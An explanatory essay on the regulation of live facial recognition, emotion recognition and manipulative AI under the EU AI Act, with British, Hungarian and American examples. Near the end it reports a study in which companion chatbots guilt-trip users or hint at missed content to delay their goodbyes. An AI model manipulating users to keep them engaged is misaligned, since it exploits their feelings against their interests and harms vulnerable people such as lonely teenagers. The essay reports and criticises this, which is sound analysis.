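Unlike tools that predict crime, which start from a file on a known person, live facial recognition starts from an unknown face in a crowd and checks whether it belongs to someone the police are looking for. To find that person, the police have to scan everyone who walks past the camera, nearly all of whom have done nothing to attract attention.

### How a camera recognises a face

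Facial recognition software finds the face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. Engineers train the software on large collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people do not. A phone that unlocks by face compares a new template with one stored template. A live police system compares each passer-by's template with all those on a watchlist and gives every pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold, nearby officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. In a retrospective search, officers compare a picture they already have, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of custody photographs.

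Raising the match threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed matches. The table uses invented numbers for a crowd of 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Others wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Medium | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| High | 14 | 1 | 93% |

A longer watchlist also produces more false alarms, because every face on it is another chance of a mistaken match. If one comparison in a billion goes wrong, a list of 10,000 faces gives one false alarm per 100,000 passers-by, and a list of 100,000 faces gives ten.

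As with predictions of rare crimes, most alerts are false if hardly anyone in the crowd is on the list. With one wanted person among the 100,000, the high threshold would produce an average of 0.7 correct alerts and one false one. The British Transport Police had a similar result when they tried the technology at London railway stations. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was wrong, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports final totals of more than 500,000 faces scanned, one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, at a cost of £320,000.

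Police forces usually report errors as a share of all the faces they scan, which makes the error rate tiny. In Western Australia, a five-month trial produced nine false alerts from 1,380,882 scans, and the police gave the error rate as 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes that calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The trial led to 122 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, up to 7% of alerts were false, about ten thousand times the police's figure. Passers-by can use the lower figure to judge how likely the police are to stop them by mistake, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the higher one.

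### Can anyone consent to facial surveillance?

The philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019) that nobody can validly consent to facial recognition, although companies often defend it on the grounds that people agreed to it. They build on the work of Nancy Kim, a legal scholar who studies when consent should count.

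Part of the argument for a ban is that people cannot understand the risks. A shopper who accepts a scan today does not know who will hold the template of their face in ten years or what other data the holder will combine it with. If the template is stolen, the shopper cannot change their face as they would a password. Thieves have already taken the face images of about 184,000 travellers from a contractor working for the American border agency.

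Refusing a face scan is also impractical. *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) notes that cameras can capture faces from far away and in bulk, and that hiding your face often looks more suspicious than covering your hands. If a sign at a station entrance announces face scanning, passengers must accept the scan or miss the train. Facebook offered its users a real choice in 2019, but *Why You Can’t Really Consent to Facebook’s Facial Recognition* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2019) argues that the offer was too tainted for anyone to truly accept it.

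Selinger and Hartzog also argue that if enough people accept the cameras, those who refused lose their obscurity too. They want to protect obscurity, the safety people have when information about them is hard to find or piece together. A woman who walks into a clinic is visible to everyone in the street, but almost none of them know who she is. Kaplan's *To be a face in the crowd* explains that recognition software removes this anonymity and lets whoever holds the footage build detailed profiles from people's ordinary errands.

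These arguments do not show that the right is inalienable, meaning that its holder could not give it up even with full information and a free choice. The points about risk and refusal concern defective consent, which better conditions could fix. For example, someone who unlocks a phone with a face template that never leaves the device understands the arrangement well enough and can use a passcode instead. The point about obscurity is closer to the case against selling votes, because people may be able to consent to their own loss but not to everyone else's.

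Taken alone, the complaint about unknown risks would also rule out consent to surgery and genetic tests, because people do not know all the consequences of those either. The collective argument is better, but it is not enough by itself to justify a ban, because communities can make collective decisions in other ways. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) suggests assemblies that would give or refuse consent to the use of data on behalf of a group. An assembly could take the loss of obscurity into account, but its majority might also approve cameras that mostly scan a minority's neighbourhood.

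Police do not rely on consent to use facial recognition, so the case against police use needs another basis. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters after a false match and held him for almost 30 hours. Williams later said he would object even if the technology became accurate, because he did not want officers at his daughters' door after a protest the government disliked. Selinger and Hartzog agree, so their objection to police use is based on principle. They argue that perfect accuracy might increase the danger because officials would find the technology irresistible.

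### Do harmless uses lead to harmful ones?

Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that only a ban is enough, because even seemingly benign uses help normalize mass surveillance. This is a slippery-slope argument, so it needs a mechanism by which one step leads people to take the next. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several such mechanisms in 2003, and at least three could apply here.

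Existing surveillance can make facial recognition in public places easier to introduce. A town that would never pay for face-scanning cameras may buy ordinary ones to deter burglars. Adding recognition software is then cheap, so opponents can no longer use cost as one of their best arguments. People also tend to judge what is acceptable by what is already common, so travellers who show their faces to an airport gate may object less to a camera in the street. Becoming used to surveillance can also weaken Americans' constitutional protection against searches, which depends largely on how much privacy they can reasonably expect.

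These mechanisms do not work equally well at every step. Face unlocking on a phone doesn't give the police a camera or a database, so it could lead to wider uses only through habit. The evidence for that is weak. Apple introduced face unlocking in 2017, and San Francisco, where iPhones are common, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. People can apparently accept one use and reject the other. The legal mechanism isn't automatic either. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that people keep some constitutional protection when they go out in public.

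Cost explains the expansion in London much better, because each stage could reuse software, watchlists and trained officers from the one before. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. In October 2025 the force began a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. By June 2026 it planned to extend the technology in the West End and Soho, as Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports. That October it announced permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

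Supporters can reply that the police expanded the system because it worked, which is how public services ought to develop. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody chose the result, but it does not help someone who would have accepted a van for an afternoon, though not permanent cameras, and who was told at the start that only the van was under discussion. The argument about gradual expansion supports a ban on shared databases and camera networks more than a ban on face unlocking.

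### The case against a general ban

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants to ban all government use of facial recognition but not private use. Police officers can use force, have wide discretion and have often used it unequally, and EFF thinks this technology would make all of that worse. A ban on private use would stop people from unlocking their phones with their faces. It would also stop research such as the 2018 work of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which exposed the software's racial and gender bias, and public demonstrations of the technology by opponents of surveillance.

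EFF would instead require a company to get written consent before making a faceprint (EFF's word for a template). The company could not sell faceprints, keep them longer than necessary, or make people who refused pay more or queue longer. People could sue a company that violated their rights. Illinois has had a law of this kind since 2008, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million under it for making faceprints of its users without permission.

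In a public place, EFF's consent rule would work much like a ban, because a shop cannot tell which customers have agreed without also scanning the faces of those who haven't. EFF itself says the rule would stop shops from scanning everyone who walks in. It therefore disagrees with Selinger and Hartzog mainly about uses that people seek out individually, where consent is most plausible. The ban on retaliation would also remove much of the pressure to agree, although people would still know little about the long-term risks.

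Others also reject a complete ban on police use. Gikay, in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real time use*, defends the AI Act's approach of allowing limited live identification under conditions. The best argument for this view is the case of a child missing at a busy station. Under a ban without exceptions, the police could not run facial recognition on the station's cameras, even if they had a photograph of the child and an hour to search. Opponents of the exception have to argue that the risk of later abuse outweighs the child's safety, or that officers could search almost as well without the software.

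### Live identification under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(h) bans police and other law enforcement bodies from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. The ban is on use, so companies may still sell the systems, and a supermarket that scans its customers falls under data protection law instead. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the current text of the article, allows live identification where it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

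1. searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on a list that includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

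These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing some or all of them, and that law may be stricter than the Act. The police must then assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. For each use, they need permission from a court or an independent authority, which must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate and that its duration, area and targets are as limited as possible. In an emergency, the police may start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

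The official reason for the ban, given in *Recital 32* of the Act's preamble, is that live identification may affect the private lives of much of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining assemblies. The recital also mentions inaccurate and discriminatory results.

The exception for missing people fits this reason fairly well, because a few hours of scanning at one station, with a judge's permission, will not make a population feel constantly watched. The police still scan every passenger to find one child, though. Biometric Update's *UN rights chief remote biometric surveillance of protests brings unacceptable risks* quotes a letter in which Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called the scanning of crowds indiscriminate.

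The exception for suspects fits the stated reason less well, because a large city always has suspects. Suppose the police in one city want 365 people for offences on the list, and a court allows one day of scanning for each. The cameras could then run every day of the year even though each permission was narrow, and a court that considers one request at a time may never consider the total. An annual limit on hours of scanning would fit that reason better than another test of necessity in each case.

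This weakness follows from the phrase "strictly necessary". Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator's guide, says that Article 5 must be applied case by case. Even so, the procedure gives people much more protection than a police force's own policy would. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, also describes the precedent as valuable, because it establishes in law that some uses of AI need a ban.

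A second gap is that the Act treats live identification differently from later searches. A protester who fears ending up on a government list has the same reason to stay at home whether the police identify her during the march or the next morning. The distinction makes more sense as a protection against mistakes, since officers in the street have little time to check a live alert. The Act treats later searches as high-risk and forbids untargeted ones with no link to a crime, but the duties for high-risk systems of this kind do not apply yet.

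### Clearview AI and the ban on scraping

A watchlist limits live identification to people the police already have pictures of. Clearview AI, an American company, removed that limit by collecting photographs from social media and other websites without asking permission. It had about three billion photographs by early 2020 and claimed ten billion by October 2021. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get other pictures of that person, with links that often reveal a name.

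Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases like Clearview's. Unlike the ban on live identification, it has no exception for serious crime and no authorisation procedure. A strict rule is easier to justify here because a database of everyone's faces makes every later search easy, including searches by a future government or a thief. Clearview also didn't get consent from the people in its database, many of whom are there only because a friend or a newspaper posted their picture.

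The wording still leaves gaps. The ban covers faces but not voices, and a company may scrape pictures of one particular person. The ban therefore does not apply to an investigator who collects photographs of a named suspect.

Enforcement is the larger problem. Before the ban took effect, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had fined Clearview about €90 million. The company answered that it had no office or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. The ban does not make those fines easier to collect. European authorities have more power over Clearview's potential customers. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using the service. If no European police force or company may buy it, the ban achieves part of its aim even while the database stays in America.

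### Inferring beliefs and sexuality from a face

Article 5(1)(g) concerns systems that sort people instead of identifying them. It bans software that uses biometric data to deduce sensitive traits, such as religion, politics or sexuality. The ban does not cover sorting by age or hair colour.

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could tell gay men from straight men in 81% of pairs of photographs from a dating site. Critics replied that the software may have picked up grooming, glasses and camera angles rather than anything in the faces themselves. The case for a ban hardly depends on who was right, because unreliable software will label people falsely and reliable software will expose people who have good reason to hide. The objection to such software is one of principle, since a government that punishes homosexuality could do more harm with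 a more accurate version.

The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the ban. The article permits the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which is sensible because a developer may need to check that training photographs include enough people with dark skin. But it also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, this exemption would let the police sort suspects by apparent religion or ethnicity, although other laws on discrimination and police data would still apply. The police would then have more freedom than anyone else to use such labels, even though they have the most power to harm people on the basis of them.

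### What British police have found

The United Kingdom allows live facial recognition without any comparable list of purposes, so it shows what happens without a ban. The figures below come from the Metropolitan Police, Liang and press reports.

| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
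| British Transport Police, London stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

More than a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The number of scans and the single false alert in Croydon come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. In Sussex, police scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests in 2025, according to South West Londoner. That is about one arrest for every 3,500 faces scanned.

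These results weaken the claim that live facial recognition does not work, but they do not show how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office, the British interior ministry, also credits the Croydon cameras with good results, citing a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the year before. Nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused without a comparison with similar areas that had none.

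Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But if 30% of the people scanned were Black and each false alert were independent, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 600. Even if half were Black, it would do so about one time in 18. The software may not be to blame, since a watchlist with many Black faces will also produce more false matches with Black passers-by, but people whom officers stop by mistake bear the same burden either way.

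Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, was one such person. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court and lost. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police called the judgment a victory for public safety and said it had made more than 2,100 arrests using the technology.

Retrospective searches may cause more wrongful arrests than live ones, because the officer has nobody present to compare with the picture. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators did not know a match was a lead rather than evidence, and that some uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also said the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn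 Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). A ban on live use would not prevent any of these problems. The Home Office says a more accurate algorithm will be available from 2027, but investigators will still need to be taught that a match is only a lead.

The government has chosen to manage the risks of facial recognition. Under the plan it published on 4 November 2026, police may use the technology only where they believe wanted people could be present, independent testers must check the software for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The government is also paying to triple the number of vans with live cameras.

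Britain uses the technology for purposes that EU law would not allow. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, officers used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. None of the three European exceptions covers such routine checks. The other 79 were stopped without being arrested, though many people will think the seven arrests justify that.

### Hungary and the American cities

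In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed bans on Pride marches in the name of child protection, and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned assembly. Participants could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). This is close to the abuse that Selinger and Hartzog warn of, and the AI Act's ban on live identification had already applied in Hungary since February.

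Attending a march is far less serious than an offence with a four-year sentence, so using live identification to enforce the law would have been illegal. The police, however, could photograph the marchers and send the pictures for comparison afterwards. Civil liberties groups argued that a fast enough search still counts as real-time, and the Act's definition does include short delays to prevent evasion. But the Act sets no maximum delay, so a government can test how long a delay is allowed.

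Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite the threat, with the mayor's support. Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people came, and the police later said they would not pursue those who took part. This is only weak evidence against the claim that facial recognition deters assembly, because someone marching with 100,000 others and the mayor's support runs a smaller risk than one of thirty protesters in a provincial town.

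Restrictions on facial recognition spread quickly in the United States, but some did not last. San Francisco banned its agencies from using the technology in 2019, and in August 2020 Selinger and Hartzog listed thirteen cities and towns with such bans. California stopped the police from using it with body cameras for three years, but let that moratorium expire at the end of 2022. Virginia effectively banned local police from using it in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later.

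New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the city council let officers request searches to identify suspects in violent cases. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the police had also received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for about two years, which the council's rules did not allow. The newspaper also reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring police forces to run searches that the officers' own cities had forbidden.

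The New Orleans council had the authority to change its ban, and it did so openly. But the private alerts and borrowed searches gave police the benefit of the technology while the ban was still in force. EFF therefore argues that a ban on government use should also stop agencies from buying facial recognition services or using results that somebody else has obtained. Without such a clause, police who are forbidden to own the cameras could still act on the alerts.

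## Reading emotions and manipulating behaviour

Emotion recognition software tries to infer what a person feels from their face, voice or signals such as heart rate. Call centres can use it to check whether their staff sound friendly, and schools to check whether pupils are paying attention. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) ban AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerability. In both cases, the reasons lawmakers gave also apply to uses that the bans don't cover.

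### What the emotion ban covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion from it. The ban does not cover software that detects an employee's smile, but it does cover software that infers from the smile that the employee is happy. A television company may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Pain and tiredness are physical states, so a system that warns pilots when they seem tired does not read emotions in the legal sense.

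The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and gestures. Article 5 does not stop an employer from searching the wording of staff emails for signs of frustration, although data protection or employment law might. An employer can also use software to count smiles and reward the staff who smile most, as long as the software does not infer how they feel.

### Weak science and unequal power

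*Recital 44* of the EU AI Act gives the two official reasons for the ban, that emotion recognition is unreliable and that it intrudes on people with little power to object. The software is unreliable partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person expresses them differently at different times.

The scientific complaint closely follows "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered", a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They examined about 1,000 studies and found that angry people scowl less than 30% of the time on average. People also scowl when concentrating or when they have just heard a bad joke.

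Even software that detected every scowl would be bad at detecting anger. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are angry and 30 of those scowl. If 10% of the other 900 also scowl, the software finds 120 scowling people, only a quarter of whom are angry. It also misses the 70 angry people who don't scowl.

Later research is more mixed. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to classify 16 facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to appear in certain situations, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. Faces evidently carry some information, but the researchers did not ask anyone in the videos what they felt. Many accuracy figures also don't measure what people felt, because developers often test their systems on pictures that other people have labelled. In AffectNet,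 a widely used collection of these pictures, two labellers agreed on the emotion only about 61% of the time.

Newer models can also use context that a face alone does not provide. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional understanding, which included questions such as how a person in a described situation would probably feel. The models scored 81% on average, compared with 56% for people. An employer with a camera in the office could supply much of a similar description from emails, calendars and sickness records, though the camera alone would not provide one.

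Weak science alone would therefore support only a moratorium, but the objection to the power that emotion recognition gives employers gets stronger as accuracy improves. At present, a call-centre worker can be polite to a customer she despises without her manager knowing what she feels. The employer is entitled to the politeness. With a perfect emotion reader, the employer could also require her to mean it, or promote only workers who liked their managers.

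Software that reads employees' emotions all day removes the limits that apply when managers read faces. Managers do it only now and then, they keep no record of every expression, and employees can read the manager's face in return. European human rights law treats the inner side of freedom of thought as absolute, although it is unsettled whether a passing emotion counts as a thought. The ban therefore has a better basis in dignity than in the claim that people dislike being watched, because the dignity argument is about a form of treatment, inspecting the feelings of someone who cannot safely refuse.

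### An experiment on dignity at work

Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, tested how people see a related practice, safety monitoring in a factory. In late 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults from a nationally representative panel read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose employer was introducing a new safety system. The system monitored for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Of the participants, 723 read that human supervisors did the monitoring, 733 that AI did it, and 716 that AI and supervisors did it together.

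Participants thought AI would be about as effective as human supervisors, but rated it about 0.4 standard deviations lower on respect for workers' dignity and about 0.45 lower on privacy. If the ratings followed a bell curve, AI's average dignity rating would be lower than about two thirds of the ratings for human supervisors. Adding a supervisor to the AI system barely changed the dignity rating, which was still 0.37 lower. Expected job satisfaction (0.15 lower with AI alone) and how meaningful the work seemed (0.11 lower) fell much less.

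These results suggest that some of the public objection is based on principle, because participants did not think AI did the job worse. They also count against the idea that human oversight would be enough to answer the objection. But the evidence is limited. Nikolova describes the analysis of dignity as post hoc, and the participants were judging an imaginary factory. They had also read that all three systems did the same job, so it is not surprising that they rated the systems as similarly effective.

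The system in the experiment checked for fatigue, not emotions, so Article 5(1)(f) would not ban it. Participants still saw a loss of dignity in the monitoring, even though it was meant to protect the worker. A good purpose may therefore not be enough to make monitoring acceptable, which is a reason to keep the ban's safety exception narrow.

### Where the emotion ban stops

The medical exception is easy to defend when the software serves the person it watches, as when a therapist uses it to help a patient with depression. The safety exception is easier to abuse, because an employer can describe almost any monitoring as a safety measure. The exception does not cover general monitoring of employees' stress, but EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other groups, describes the "health and safety" reasons as opaque.

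The Act lets shops read their customers' emotions, subject to its rules on high-risk systems and transparency. This fits the argument about power fairly well, since a customer who objects can usually shop elsewhere. An asylum seeker has no such choice, yet the Act still allows emotion recognition in policing and migration, as EDRi and its allies point out. It also treats lie detectors used in those areas as high-risk systems.

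The EU itself funded a trial of such technology, called iBorderCtrl, between 2016 and 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers while software looked for signs of lying. In an early test on about 30 people, the software was roughly 75% accurate. If it misjudged a quarter of honest travellers, it would flag 2,500 out of every 10,000 as liars. An asylum seeker whose case depends on officials believing her story has even more to lose from such a mistake than an office worker.

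As García Majado observed, neither official reason explains this gap. Politics explains it better. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. After negotiations with the member states' governments, only the bans in workplaces and education remained.

A defender of the exemption could say that public security justifies the intrusion. This implies that a large enough benefit can outweigh the objection to reading emotions, and that the benefit to employers is too small. That may be a good reason for a workplace ban, but it depends on weighing benefits against harms, not on an absolute right.

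European companies may also build emotion recognition systems for offices and schools abroad. EDRi and its allies object that these companies profit from human rights violations in other countries. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought the draft's ban on selling manipulative systems would cover sales to oppressive regimes. But the Act bans "placing on the market", which it defines as first making a system available on the Union market, so the ban does not cover a sale to a foreign government.

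The lack of an export ban is weaker evidence of the real reason for the ban than the police exemption is. The AI Act is mainly a law about the EU's internal market, and exports usually fall under trade policy. Still, the EU can ban exports when it thinks a product is wrong everywhere. It has banned exports of gallows and electric chairs since 2005, but not exports of software that reads schoolchildren's emotions.

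### The truck driver and the inaudible sound

Knowing what people feel makes it easier to influence them. The European Commission gives the example of a system that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft for not making clear which company would be responsible if one read people's emotions and another exploited that information.

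In 2021 the Commission illustrated its proposed ban on manipulation with a truck driver. The driver's cab plays a sound that he can't hear but that makes him drive for longer than is healthy and safe, and AI finds the frequency that works best. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that this example bordered on the fantastical. It is still a convenient way to explain Article 5(1)(a), under which an authority has to establish four things:

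1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system. Here the driver's employer does.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The sound is subliminal, because the driver is not conscious of it.
3. The technique materially distorts his behaviour. It appreciably impairs his ability to make an informed decision, and he keeps driving when he would otherwise have stopped.
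4. This causes significant harm to him or to others, or is reasonably likely to. An exhausted driver may kill someone.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems doesn't require intent to distort behaviour. The draft covered only systems used "in order to" distort behaviour, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that few sellers would admit to that aim. The final version also covers systems that have this effect, so it can apply to a chatbot that has learned manipulative techniques from its training data, even if nobody intended the chatbot to manipulate people.

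Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The authority has to show that the system distorted their behaviour and that significant harm resulted or was likely. It does not have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, because these people are already less able to protect themselves. The European Commission's examples include a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets people in poor districts with advertisements for predatory loans.

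### How much harm is significant?

Article 5 would not protect the truck driver if the sound put no one in danger and only made him choose one petrol station over another. The sound would still bypass his judgement, but the harm would almost certainly be too small for the ban to apply.

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission advises authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how it combines with other effects, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. This test makes the ban a standard in Kaplow's sense. The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented, so authorities in different countries may judge the same system differently, although the Commission can settle cross-border cases.

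A company can reduce the risk of breaking the law by explaining how its system works, giving users control over it and following industry standards. These measures are typical of risk-based management.

Small harms to many people are hard to fit into this test. Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates 2 million customers into spending €5 each on something they do not want, for a total loss of €10 million. The guidelines treat the number of victims as relevant but also require the effect on individuals to be significant, so the company would probably not be breaking Article 5 of the AI Act. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices is stricter about this kind of manipulation. It forbids distorting consumers' economic decisions and doesn't require significant harm, so the company might well be breaking it.

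Harm can also build up slowly. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare manipulation to domestic abuse, where laws focused on separate assaults missed patterns of control. Under the guidelines, authorities should now consider cumulative effects, but these remain difficult to prove.

The harm requirement is meant to keep the ban from covering ordinary advertising and other minor influences. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's article questioned whether a broad reading of the draft would outlaw Facebook or Instagram, and said that this would restrict personal freedom too much. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest borrowing a test from Canadian privacy law, based on what a reasonable person would consider appropriate. This test would also require case-by-case judgement, but an authority could condemn the way a company treats people without first proving that it had harmed them.

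### What is wrong with harmless manipulation?

The European Commission says the bans on manipulation and exploitation protect human dignity and are meant to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools". If dignity is the reason for the bans, manipulation should be objectionable even when it does no harm.

Suppose a fitness app detects when Maria feels lonely and then tells her how far her friends have walked. The messages are true, but the company sends them at those moments because envy affects her most when she is lonely. Maria walks more and becomes healthier without ever learning why. She has suffered no harm, yet many people would think the company had wronged her.

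Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius use a definition of manipulation that explains this reaction. A manipulator intentionally but covertly uses another person's decision-making for the manipulator's own ends, by exploiting some vulnerability. The definition does not require harm. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that coercion takes away people's options, while manipulation corrupts the way they choose between them. By using Maria's loneliness instead of telling her that walking was good for her heart, the company avoided giving her a reason she could consider and reject.

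However, not all manipulation is hidden. A man who makes his sister feel guilty until she lends him money may be manipulating her even if she knows what he is doing. The philosopher Robert Noggle therefore argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulators themselves consider ideal. On this view, the brother manipulates his sister if he tries to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should.

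Both accounts are hard to apply to AI, because they depend on what the manipulator intends. Trial and error may have led Maria's app to send messages in the evening, when they work best, without anyone at the company knowing that loneliness was the reason. One solution is to ask whether the influence bypassed her judgement, and then whether the company set the goal and could have checked how the app was reaching it. The company can then be responsible for the manipulation even if the app has no intentions.

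Consent can remove the objection. In an example from the guidelines, a language app uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster, but it tells them about the techniques and lets them refuse. The European Commission does not consider this manipulative. Maria might also have agreed if the company had asked her. The dignity at stake here is therefore dignity as empowerment, which is different from the kind that led to Wackenheim losing his job.

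Manipulation is wrong, but that alone does not justify making every instance illegal. People often manipulate their friends and relatives, and a court that tried to punish them would do more harm than good. A legislature can reasonably limit a ban to serious cases that an authority can identify. One way is to require significant harm, but this works poorly where the harm is slow and private.

### Companion chatbots and children

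Companion chatbots are programs that play the part of a friend or romantic partner. In a 2025 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had used one. Companies often have a financial reason to keep users talking. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

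Under the AI Act, a guilt-inducing reply could count as a manipulative technique, and a user who stays because of it has made a decision they would not otherwise have made. But ten more minutes of conversation is not significant harm, though repeated over months it might be. The European Commission mentions companion apps that make users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, and warns that simulated emotions can give children a distorted idea of human relationships.

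The Act protects lonely children better than lonely adults. Article 5(1)(b) covers children because of their age. Loneliness alone does not count as a specific social or economic situation, so an authority protecting a lonely 40-year-old would have to use Article 5(1)(a) and show that the chatbot had impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler rule in October 2025. Their bill, the GUARD Act, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. Authorities would not have to prove that a particular child had suffered harm.

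California considered a conditional version in the same year. Its legislature passed AB 1064, a bill to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. He had instead signed SB 243, which manages the risks by requiring companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and are not talking to a human. Character.AI, a leading provider that parents had sued, went further than this law by stopping open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025.

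A ban on companion chatbots is easier to defend for minors than for adults, since most people accept that adults may restrict children's choices for their own good. A ban also avoids relying on case-by-case judgement, which is difficult because the conversations are private and the damage may take months to appear. But some isolated teenagers would lose a source of comfort, and adults would have to prove their age. Companion chatbots are also hard to define, because a teenager can treat any general-purpose chatbot as a friend.

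A narrower alternative would be to ban particular techniques in products that children use, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye or pretending to be jealous of their real friends. Nobody would have to prove harm, and teenagers could still use the chatbots. An inspector could check for guilt-inducing replies by posing as a 14-year-old and saying goodbye a few hundred times.

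## AI tools that undress people in images

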